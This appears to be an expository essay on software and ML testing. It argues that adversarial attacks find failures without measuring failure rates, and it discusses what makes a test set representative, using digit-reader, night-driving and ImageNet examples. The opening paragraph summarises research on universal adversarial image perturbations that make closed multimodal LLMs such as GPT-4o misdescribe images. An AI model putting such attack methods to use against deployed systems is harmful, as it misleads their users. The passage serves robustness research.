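Researchers have also built universal perturbations for models that take both images and text. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, looked for a pattern that makes a commercial model describe any image as if it showed a chosen target, such as a cat. They built each pattern on open image encoders from a small set of images, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on new images. Their success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0, both older models. An attack succeeds if the model's response to the altered image is close enough to its response to the target image, so the rate also depends on how the researchers judge closeness. *LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that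 receive several images at once, reports success rates of about 70% against each of two defences.

Huang and colleagues show most clearly how much such a rate depends on the images. They built one perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, using a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, which are networks that match images with text. They then tested it on nine other CLIP encoders, changing only the images and the list of labels. The relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the nine encoders, was 63.4% on ImageNet, 57.1% on STL-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100.

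The results varied even more for models that write captions or answer questions about images. On VizWiz, a collection of questions about photographs, the same perturbation reduced BLIP2's score by 67.3% and MiniGPT-4's by 4.0%.

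## Why a count of found failures is not a failure rate

The experiments on universal perturbations measured a rate, but only for altered images. Most attacks produce only a list of failures and a number of attempts. A tester cannot conclude that a model is bad from finding 1,000 failures in an afternoon, or that it is good from finding none in a week. To see why, let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong.

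1. The failure rate $p$ weights each failing input by its probability in use.
2. An attack chooses inputs by how easily they fail. Its attempts follow a distribution $V$ of their own, which depends on the model's scores or gradients and not on how often anyone submits such inputs.
3. The number of failures the attack finds depends on $V(E)$, the share of its attempts that land in $E$.

Since $V$ can be large where $P$ is tiny, and vice versa, we can infer very little about $p$ from the number of failures found. Changing the mail can change $p$ even when the model and the attack stay the same. In the invented example of the crossed sevens, the digit reader's failure rate was about 1.3% in one country and 4.5% in another, but an attack that starts from the same 1,000 seeds finds the same failures in both.

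The attack sets a lower and an upper limit on $p$, but neither usually helps. The failure rate must be at least the total probability of the inputs on the list, which is practically zero because an exact pattern of 784 pixels hardly ever comes up twice. If the seeds are a random sample from $P$, the upper limit is the share of inputs with an error nearby. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines *adversarial robustness* as the probability that a natural input has no error within a distance $\varepsilon$. An input that the model already gets wrong has an error at distance zero, so the share with an error nearby cannot be smaller than $p$, but it can be far larger. For the digit network with a test error of 1.64% that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, the upper limit was 100%, since every image they tried had an error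 nearby.

### Rare failures next to every image

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network that generalises well could be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. They suggested that the failures are improbable but form a dense set, "much like the rational numbers", so they lie close to almost every test image, in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. In one of their illustrations, the classifier got none of the barely altered adversarial digits right, but it got 51% right when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable.

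Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the comparison with rational numbers exact. They imagined a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the failure rate is zero and a random test will never expose a failure. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so an attack succeeds from every seed, however small the allowed perturbation.

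(On a computer the same classifier would be wrong every time, because the usual number formats hold only rational numbers. Its failure rate is 0 under one distribution and 1 under another.)

So even an attack that always succeeds is compatible with a failure rate of zero. Tanay and Griffin doubted that real networks look like this. It was unclear why training would produce such a strange decision rule or how it would create the pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that deep networks are highly non-linear.

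Tanay and Griffin proposed a different geometry. Natural images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary can separate two classes correctly where it crosses the sheet, but be tilted so that it stays close to the sheet elsewhere. Suppose that natural inputs always have $x_2 = 0$ and that the correct label is the sign of $x_1$, while the classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 100x_2$. It classifies every natural input correctly, but at the point $(1, 0)$, a change of about 0.01 in $x_2$ flips its answer. Its failures fill nearly half the plane rather than small pockets, yet its failure rate on natural inputs is zero.

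Tanay and Griffin show that a linear classifier's boundary can come arbitrarily close to the data without hurting performance, provided that it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The difference between a tilted boundary and countless pockets of failures matters for repairing a model, since each needs a different fix. But the argument about counting is the same for both, because every natural input has a failure nearby and no natural input fails.

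*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with networks trained on a synthetic high-dimensional dataset. An adversary could reliably find errors even when a network's test error was below $10^{-8}$.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers had argued about the value of hunting for failures long before this. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two ways of testing. In *debug testing*, testers hunt for failures so that developers can remove them. In *operational testing*, they draw test inputs from the operational distribution and wait for failures to occur. Adversarial attacks are a form of debug testing.

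Teams that followed a development method called Cleanroom generally did no debug testing, and one critic wrote that this led to false confidence. According to Frankl and colleagues, the suggestion to skip debug testing profoundly disturbed experienced developers of software such as flight controls. Frankl and colleagues asked which kind of testing leaves a program with the lower failure rate after developers fix what the testers find.

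In their model, a program has several separate failure regions. Region $i$ has a failure rate $p_i$, the probability that an operational input lands in it, and a *detection rate* $h_i$, the probability that one debug test lands in it. Testers notice every failure, and each repair removes the whole region without breaking anything else. After $T$ tests, the expected failure rate is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-h_i)^T \;\text{ with debug testing,}\qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^T \;\text{ with operational testing.}$$

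Each term is a region's contribution to the failure rate times the chance that every test missed it.

With a single region, debug testing does better than operational testing exactly when $h > p$, that is, when the testers' guesses find failures more often than chance would. If a debug test takes ten times as much work as an operational one, the detection rate $h$ has to be about ten times the failure rate $p$ to make up for it.

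When a program has several failure regions, it also matters which ones the testers tend to find. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding regions that users almost never reach and keep missing one that users reach often. The developers repair every failure the testers find, but the program hardly improves.

In one example, a large region has a failure rate of 0.01 and five small regions have 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The testers run six tests and want a failure rate of at most 0.01. The debug testers divide the inputs into six parts, each containing one region, and run one test in each part. Their test for the large region has a 1% chance of hitting it, the same as any operational test, but they are much better than operational testers at detecting the small regions.

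| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Expected failure rate afterwards | Chance of reaching 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Debug, certain to detect each small region | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Debug, certain for four small regions, 1% for the fifth | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

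(The paper prints 0.0010 as the expected rate for the second row, but its own assumptions give 0.0099.)

With a 50% chance for each small region, the debug testers are eleven times as likely as the operational testers to find a failure, yet less likely to reach the target, because they get one chance at the large region while the operational testers get six. Debug testing still leaves a lower average failure rate in every row. A buyer who needs the program to meet a limit could therefore choose differently from one who cares about the average.

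Debug testing can also leave a lower expected failure rate when it finds fewer failures. In another example, one region has a failure rate of 0.001, which the debug testers detect fairly well, and nineteen have a rate of 0.0001 each, which they hardly ever detect. After 400 tests, operational testing is more likely to have found at least one failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves the lower expected rate, 0.00226 against 0.00250. Operational testing catches up after about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 it has reduced the rate to 0.0007, while debug testing still leaves it at 0.0019.

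The case for debug testing is stronger when a program already fails extremely rarely. Random tests will almost never expose a failure in such a program, so deliberately searching for failures is the only practical way to improve it further. But Frankl and colleagues add that debug testing cannot demonstrate the reliability it achieves. If testers find no failures, they may have tried the wrong inputs.

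A testing method's average result can also mislead because programs that look alike from the outside contain different faults, and testers don't know which faults are present (Pizza and Strigini, 1998). *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* compares two hypothetical methods. The first leaves an average failure rate of 0.01, but 4% of programs have a rate above 0.025. The second leaves a higher average, 0.015, but fewer than one program in a thousand has a rate above 0.025. Someone responsible for meeting a safety limit might well prefer the second method despite its higher average. By accounting for this variation, Pizza and Strigini found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had. Both papers use invented failure regions, however, so they show that such results are possible but not how common they are.

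### A thousand pockets and one large region

Suppose crossed sevens make up 2.5% of the digits in a post office's mail and the digit reader gets 40% of them wrong. The misread sevens form a failure region with probability 0.01. Suppose the reader's only other failures are in 1,000 pockets close to ordinary digits, each with probability $10^{-12}$, so that together they account for one digit in a billion.

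A pixel attack with a small budget finds all 1,000 pockets but misses the crossed sevens, because it never adds a crossbar. The developers repair every failure it found, and the failure rate falls from 0.010000001 to 0.01, a change too small for anyone at the post office to notice.

Now suppose that the testers had instead taken 500 digits at random from the mail and had people label them. The probability that all 500 miss the large region is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The testers should expect about five failures, all of them crossed sevens, and repairing that one region would bring the failure rate down to one in a billion. The random sample has almost no chance of finding a pocket (about one in two million), but the large region causes ten million times as many failures in the mail as the 1,000 pockets combined.

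Which failures an attack finds depends on which inputs it can reach. An attack that added pen strokes might find the crossed sevens within a few tries. Once the developers have repaired the large region, testers would need about a billion randomly chosen labelled digits to expect a single failure, but the attack would still find the pockets in an afternoon.

The example also assumes, as the model of Frankl and colleagues does, that a fix removes failures and adds none. Retraining a neural network may add some. When Ford and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary one classified 85.7% of images correctly after a severe loss of contrast, and the adversarially trained one only 55.3%. A count of repaired adversarial examples would not include those new mistakes.

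### Bugs that take 5,000 years to appear

Conventional software also has bugs that everyday use rarely reveals. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) cite a 1984 study by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the bugs in some software systems would have taken 5,000 years of everyday use to reveal. Zhao and colleagues think it unwise to spend a whole testing budget on such bugs.

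Rare bugs can together cause frequent failures. If a program contains 1,000 bugs and each causes a failure once in 5,000 years, one installation will fail about every five years, and 1,000 installations will have about 200 failures a year. The harm from the bugs depends on their combined failure rate and on how much people use the program, and a count of bugs includes neither.

Zhao and colleagues argue that testers of neural networks waste effort when they collect as many adversarial examples as possible. They propose looking for *operational adversarial examples*, which have a relatively high chance of coming up in use. This is a stricter requirement than looking natural. For example, a crossed seven looks natural anywhere, but it is likely to come up only where people write sevens that way.

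The paper proposes a loop in which testers estimate the operational distribution, pick seeds that are both common and likely to be near a failure, and search around each seed for natural-looking failures. They then retrain the model and assess its reliability. If it isn't reliable enough, they return to choosing seeds. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, and the loop can be no better than its estimate of the operational distribution. Reliability assessment needs to be a separate step because the share of searches that succeed is not a failure rate unless the testers correct for how they chose the inputs.

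### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

Ford and colleagues show that nearby failures and frequent failures are closely linked for images with random noise, unlike in the pockets example, where the two are unrelated.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance $d$, and that we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when it exceeds $d$, so the error rate in noise, $r$, is

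$$r = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(r).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a typical $L_2$ length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 5.5. At an error rate of 1%, the boundary is only 0.23 from the image, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Even at an error rate of one in a billion, it is only 0.60 away. If an image had just three numbers, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the boundary at 0.23 would be farther away than most noisy copies. When images have thousands of numbers, we should expect a classifier that sometimes errs in noise to have errors near the original image too, and we don't need strange pockets to explain them.

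Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they measured the noise level at which a network made 1% errors, and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the results were close to the prediction. For one picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

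They also use a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. If a share $r < 1/2$ of an image's noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(r)$ of an error. For a given $r$, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. The five models they tested were near this limit.

A tester who measures a clear error rate in noise can expect, even before running an attack, to find errors close to the original images. In networks like these, the errors seem to come from a boundary close to the data, as Tanay and Griffin proposed, rather than from isolated pockets. Measuring errors in noise is also an easy way to check a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only hidden their gradients, and none reduced the errors in noise.

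Inferring an error rate from a nearby error is much less safe than the reverse. The rational-number classifier has errors at every distance, yet its error rate in Gaussian noise is zero. Even with a flat boundary, increasing the distance from 0.23 to 0.60, a factor of 2.6, reduces the error rate by a factor of ten million.

The older digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues show how wrong such a calculation can be. For one network, the average adversarial change had an $L_2$ length of about 1.6. If a flat boundary lay at that distance from every image, noise of 0.3 per pixel would cause about three errors in 100 million, but the network got 5% of the noisy digits wrong. Some of the digits were probably much closer to the boundary than average, and the boundary was probably curved, but we cannot infer either from an average attack distance.

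The answer also applies to only one kind of noise at one strength. If a scanner's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a flat boundary at 0.23 is 23 standard deviations away, and the error rate drops from 1% to less than $10^{-100}$. Better accuracy in noise also does not always carry over to other disturbances. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, which raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five strengths, but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. At the strongest noise level it got 57% right, but only 10% when the noisy images came from compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. The link itself also had an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes better than before but did no better in noise.

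So a tester can use an attack to estimate the error rate in noise if they also know that the boundary is nearly flat and what noise the inputs will have. To estimate the failure rate on the mail, the tester would have to know how noisy the mail is and count the errors that noise doesn't cause, such as the crossed sevens.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that the inputs come from ordinary use. Someone who wants the model to fail can submit an image from a pocket every time, and then it hardly matters that only one in a trillion digits from ordinary mail would fall in one.

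In a passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game* under his own name, Ian Goodfellow argues that how much volume errors occupy in the input space is mostly irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether they work on many models and whether an attacker can repeat them. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only one altered image for each seed and budget, so its images occupy no volume, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify them.

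Goodfellow is right that the failure rate on ordinary mail is a poor measure of security. But the number of failures found isn't a good one either, because an attacker needs only one that works. Repairing 999 of the 1,000 pockets helps only if the last one is much harder to find. A better measure would be how much effort an attacker needs, including an attacker who doesn't follow the tester's rules.

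Gilmer and colleagues devote most of their paper to those rules. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind.

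Nobody had managed to break one MNIST network by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. A cruder attack drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable. Half the time, this attack found an error in six tries or fewer.

An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's failure rate is $p$, this takes $1/p$ tries on average, or about 120 for a digit reader that fails on 0.83% of inputs. Against this attacker, the failure rate is what matters, so a defence that raises it makes the system less secure. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raised the test error.

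Most systems will face both ordinary users and attackers. As with universal perturbations, the overall failure rate then depends on $q$, here the share of inputs that attackers submit. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of an undefended model with two defended ones. One defended model, ALP, made more errors than the undefended model on ordinary images and fewer under attack, so it was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model was never the best choice.

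The 7.1% figure applies to attackers who use a particular ten-step gradient attack within a fixed budget, and a different attack could change the break-even point a lot. Someone also has to estimate $q$. Zhao and colleagues left malicious attackers out of their proposal because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

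## What a representative test set is and what could show it

To estimate how often the digit reader fails on ordinary mail, its vendor needs test digits that can stand in for the digits on that mail. People call such a test set *representative*, but they use the word for several properties, and a test set can have one without the others.

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued uses of the word in four papers that appeared in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six uses they found. In one, a writer simply asserts that a sample is representative. In another, the word is a placeholder until the writer explains how they drew the sample. The remaining four are properties that a test set could actually have:

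- Nothing favoured some inputs over others, as in a random sample from $P$.
- The set is a miniature of the population, so each group has the same share of the test set as of the inputs in use.
- The set covers the population, with at least one example of every relevant kind of input.
- The examples are typical of the population or of groups within it.

### Four test sets for the same mail

Take the invented figures from earlier, where crossed sevens make up 2% of the mail and the reader gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% of everything else. Its failure rate is about 1.3%. The vendor could defend each of these test sets as representative:

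| Test set | Property it has | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 digits picked at random from the mail | No selection | 1.3% |
| 10,000 digits by students who never cross their sevens, with each digit as common as in the mail | Miniature, as far as the ten digits go | 0.5% |
| 100 plain examples of each digit, plus 100 crossed sevens | Coverage | 4.1% |
| The most ordinary examples of each digit | Typical cases | 0.5% or less |

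The random sample is right on average, but a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no crossed sevens. Surveys have the same problem. In *Sample representation in the social sciences*, Kino Zhao (2020) points out that a random sample of a country's people can happen to be wealthier than the population as a whole. The set built for coverage makes the reader look three times worse than it is, because crossed sevens make up 9% of the set but only 2% of the mail.

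Dataset makers appeal to coverage more often than to proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets in one track of NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 61% used the idea of coverage and 14% used the idea of a miniature (a paper could use both). The documentation for one dataset simply asserted that the dataset was "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". So when makers call a dataset representative, the share of its items that a model gets wrong may not estimate any failure rate.

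Benchmarks for language models can also have wide coverage and still be unlike real use. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering a total of 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset as one case and found that 56% of the cases were translations from English. Native speakers of the target language did not choose the questions in such a test, so it may include few that they would ask a model themselves.

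For a failure rate, the most useful definition comes from medical research. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, call a study representative if its estimate generalises to the target population. Random sampling can achieve this, and so can estimating each group separately or applying a statistical correction. By this definition, the coverage set in the table qualifies once its errors are weighted by each group's share of the mail, which again gives 1.3%. The students' digits can't qualify, however many there are, because they include no crossed sevens to weight.

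### Removing the night

All four properties relate a test set to $P$, and none involves the model. An attack's output depends on the model, the seeds, the budget and perhaps some random numbers, but not on $P$. It should therefore be possible to make a test set unrepresentative without changing what an attack finds.

Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian-detection model on 10,000 road images, 2,000 of them taken at night, and that 20% of the scenes drivers encounter are also at night. The model errs on 1% of daytime images and 12% of night-time ones. Its failure rate is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 3.2\%$, and the test set gives about that figure. If the carmaker deletes the night-time images, the test error falls to 1%, less than a third of the true failure rate.

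An attack that works on one seed at a time will not reveal that the night-time images were deleted. If it found an error near 7,900 of the 8,000 daytime images before the deletion, it will find the same 7,900 errors afterwards, given the same random numbers. The overall success rate may change a little, because it is now an average over different seeds. It could well fall, because the model was less reliable at night and the night-time images were probably easier to attack. Deleting them would then make the model look slightly more robust.

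An ordinary attack also can't recreate the missing night images from the daytime ones, however long it runs, because it can change each image only slightly. Suppose the average pixel value is 0.45 in a daytime image and 0.15 in a picture of the same street at night. The average change is then at least 0.30, so the largest change to any pixel is at least 0.30 too. That is almost ten times the $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031 used for one CIFAR-10 defence. In $L_2$, an average change of 0.30 over the 196,608 numbers of an ImageNet picture has a length of at least $0.30 \times \sqrt{196{,}608}$, or 133, while a typical limit is about 3.

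An attack built on an image generator could turn daytime images into night-time ones if the generator had learned to draw night scenes. The attack might usefully expose the tested model's weakness in the dark, but it would expose the same weakness whether or not the test set contained night-time images. The failures may prompt a tester to check the test set for such images, and that check would show whether they are missing.

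The definition by Rudolph and colleagues requires the estimate to generalise, and whether it does can depend on the model. If a model errs on 3% of images both by day and by night, daytime images alone would give the right failure rate, but they would give the wrong one for the carmaker's model. To tell these cases apart, testers need the error rate at night, which an attack on daytime seeds does not provide.

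The EU's AI Act also treats representative data and resistance to attack separately. For high-risk AI systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to take account of the setting where people will use it, including its geography. Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Neither article applies directly to the carmaker's pedestrian detector, because the EU regulates cars under separate vehicle-safety rules. But the maker of a high-risk system that identifies people on street cameras, day and night, could show that the system resists attacks and still breach Article 10 because its test data include no night-time images.

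### Where the test inputs came from

Random sampling became the standard in survey research after a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. As Kino Zhao explains, Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling, not to the sample. To tell whether a test set is representative in that sense, people need a record of how its makers chose the images, because the images alone can't show it.

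A large sample cannot replace such a record. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* asked more than 10 million Americans about that year's presidential election and received 2.4 million answers, 57% of them for Alfred Landon, who got 38% of the vote. With that many answers, the usual margin of sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the poll was wrong by 19 points. The usual textbook explanation is that the magazine's address lists favoured the wealthy. Kino Zhao notes that others blame the three-quarters of people who never replied. A test set of a million images could be unrepresentative for either reason, for instance if its makers collected images taken only from expensive cars or threw away the ones that nobody could label.

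Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that dataset makers document the original population, the sampling method, the purpose of the sample and the sense in which they want it to be representative. Calling a sample "random" means little without naming the population. Wagstaff's postal codes, for example, were a random sample of codes but not of mail. Such records are often missing. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined include details about their annotators, such as origin or education.

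Even a perfect random sample represents only the inputs that were available to sample. A tester can draw from last year's mail but wants to know how the model will perform on next year's. If the office starts to receive letters from a country where people cross their sevens, last year's sample will no longer represent the mail it receives.

The most direct way to check a test set is to compare it with logs of actual use. The post office could take 1,000 scans from its logs, count the crossed sevens, ballpoint pens and smudges, and do the same for the vendor's test digits. This comparison doesn't use the digit reader's answers. But logs can be selective too. If the old sorting machine sent every envelope it couldn't read to a clerk and stored only the rest, its logs lack the digits that the new reader is likely to get wrong.

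For language models, *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes part of this comparison easier. A user describes what they want a model to do, and the tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for relevant items. In one evaluation, a language model judged 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant when the searches were for subjects taken from the benchmarks themselves, such as law or marketing. The share was only 56% for concrete tasks taken from a collection of real-world AI uses, such as tips for winter gardening.

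Diddee and colleagues suggest that benchmarks contain few items for such specific requests, though the search may also have missed some. The tool can show that a use is absent or nearly absent from the benchmarks, but not how common that use is.

### Comparing two samples

The tester can also run a statistical test for whether a sample of logged inputs and the test set came from the same distribution. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe several such tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses one number per image, such as the share of light pixels. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the fractions of the two samples that fall below the threshold.

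With 1,000 images in each sample, testers usually conclude that the distributions differ if the statistic exceeds about 0.061. Suppose the test set contains no crossed sevens but otherwise matches the mail. The missing images are 2% of the mail, so the true difference cannot exceed 0.02 at any threshold, whatever number the tester computes from each image. The test will usually miss this difference, even though leaving out those images lowers the expected test error from 1.3% to 0.5%.

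Larger samples cause the opposite problem. With 10 million images on each side, a difference of 0.0006 is enough to conclude that the distributions differ. A scanner that makes every image slightly brighter could easily cause a difference that small, and the reader might handle both versions equally well. These tests check for any difference, but the tester wants to know about those that change the failure rate.

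Testing one feature at a time can also miss differences in how features combine. Suppose 20% of road scenes are at night and 10% contain a pedestrian, both in use and in the test set, but no test image shows a pedestrian at night. Each feature matches on its own, and only a comparison of the two together reveals the gap. Some measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, compare many features at once. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that such comparisons generally take a lot of computation when the samples are large and have many dimensions.

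Someone also has to choose the features, and survey researchers have done this for decades without agreeing. Kino Zhao compares how three national mental health surveys corrected their samples to match the population. The American survey adjusted for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban the area was. The German one adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and the Australian one made no such adjustment. The American and German surveys included very little justification for their choices. Zhao still prefers checking a sample's balance to relying on random selection, because truly random samples are rare in the social sciences and testers can at least improve a sample if they know how it is imbalanced.

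### A written model of the operating conditions

Another approach is to write down an approximation of $P$ and draw the tests from it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, motivates this with a system that correctly classifies 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. One tester uses pictures of 100 dogs and 900 cats and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers would have got this figure if they had weighted their results for dogs and cats by the actual numbers of each.

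An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system has to work. Wiesbrock's larger example is a driverless train, for which the method goes roughly as follows:

1. List what can occur and with which properties, such as the type of line, the curvature of each piece of track, the signals and the weather. Divide continuous properties into ranges, so that "very curved" is one option among a few.
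2. Treat each combination of options as a class of situations and give it a probability. Nobody could fill in all these probabilities by hand. The tester states how common each option is on its own and describes how the options depend on one another (it is warmer in summer, for example), and an algorithm works out probabilities for the combinations.
3. Draw classes at random with these probabilities, and turn each into a concrete test.

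The number of tests can then be calculated with ordinary statistics from the failure rate the operator will accept and the confidence they want. Conventional *combinatorial testing* covers as many combinations of features as possible with few tests. Wiesbrock points out that it would pick about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, regardless of how common each is in Germany.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes until the system is likely to fail equally often on any sample from the same class. How to divide them therefore depends on the model under test, since a division that matters for one system may not matter for another. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but argues that any approximation of the population is better than none.

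That seems too generous. A tester who believed that 90% of German pets were dogs, and weighted by that belief, would get an accuracy of 86%. Weighting dogs and cats equally, which takes no information, would give 90%, much closer to the truth. A written model of $P$ needs checking against real data before anyone relies on its numbers (Wiesbrock lists such a comparison among its uses). It also gives no probability to anything its makers left out, so someone who lists the ten digits, three kinds of pen and five kinds of paper will draw a crossed seven only by accident.

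### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Even if a test set gives every class the right probability, someone still has to choose the images within each class. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found how much this choice can matter when they tried to build new test sets to match those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, matched the keywords behind each category, and had two graduate students do the work of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period. They then showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select the ones that showed a given object. The new ImageNet test set had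 10,000 images, ten for each category.

Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| A 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Best ImageNet model | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The best ImageNet model's error rate rose from 17% on the original test set to 28% on new photographs that came from the same website and were selected in nearly the same way.

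Recht and colleagues split such a change into three parts. Write $S$ for the old test set and $S'$ for the new one, $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions they came from, and $L$ for a model's error rate on each. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The drop in accuracy from the original test set to the new one has three parts. The first is the effect of years of tuning on the same test images, which can make a model look better on them than it is. The second is a difference between the distributions the two test sets were drawn from. The third is sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, this error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, far too little to explain a drop of 11 points.

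Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. If tuning to the old images had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because their designers had built on more rounds of trial and error with those images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the main cause was probably a difference between the old and new distributions, though they could not rule out that tuning had contributed about the same amount to every model's loss.

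The researchers then built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for choosing them. They removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand. Each candidate picture had a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
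| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected pictures per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs in the same proportions by category, but the models' average accuracy varies by about 14 points across the sets. It is lowest on the set that was meant to copy the original most closely. A tester who checked only the mix of categories would find no difference between the sets.

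The match may be less close than it looks. Each frequency comes from as few as ten workers, so a picture that seven of ten selected may have gained a vote or two by chance. If the Flickr pool held more doubtful pictures than the original test set, more of the new pictures would have reached the required frequency by chance, and the new set would be harder than its average frequency suggests. This could explain some of the 11.8-point drop. That part of the drop would still result from how people chose the pictures, and would give no reason to trust the original accuracies on photographs from elsewhere.

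Which of the three sets is representative depends on what the classifier is for. The most selected pictures might be best for testing a classifier that sorts clear product photographs, but one that searches holiday photos might need harder pictures than any of the three sets contains.

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test sets as on the old one. A buyer who used the old test set to pick the best model would therefore have chosen well, but would have been wrong about how often that model fails.

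### Resistance to attacks and accuracy on new photographs

Attacks might still help a tester judge how much an unrepresentative test set matters, if models that resist attacks also held up better on new natural images. Recht and colleagues made a first check of this with one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It lost almost exactly as much accuracy on the new images as they would have predicted from its accuracy on the old ones, so adversarial training had not helped.

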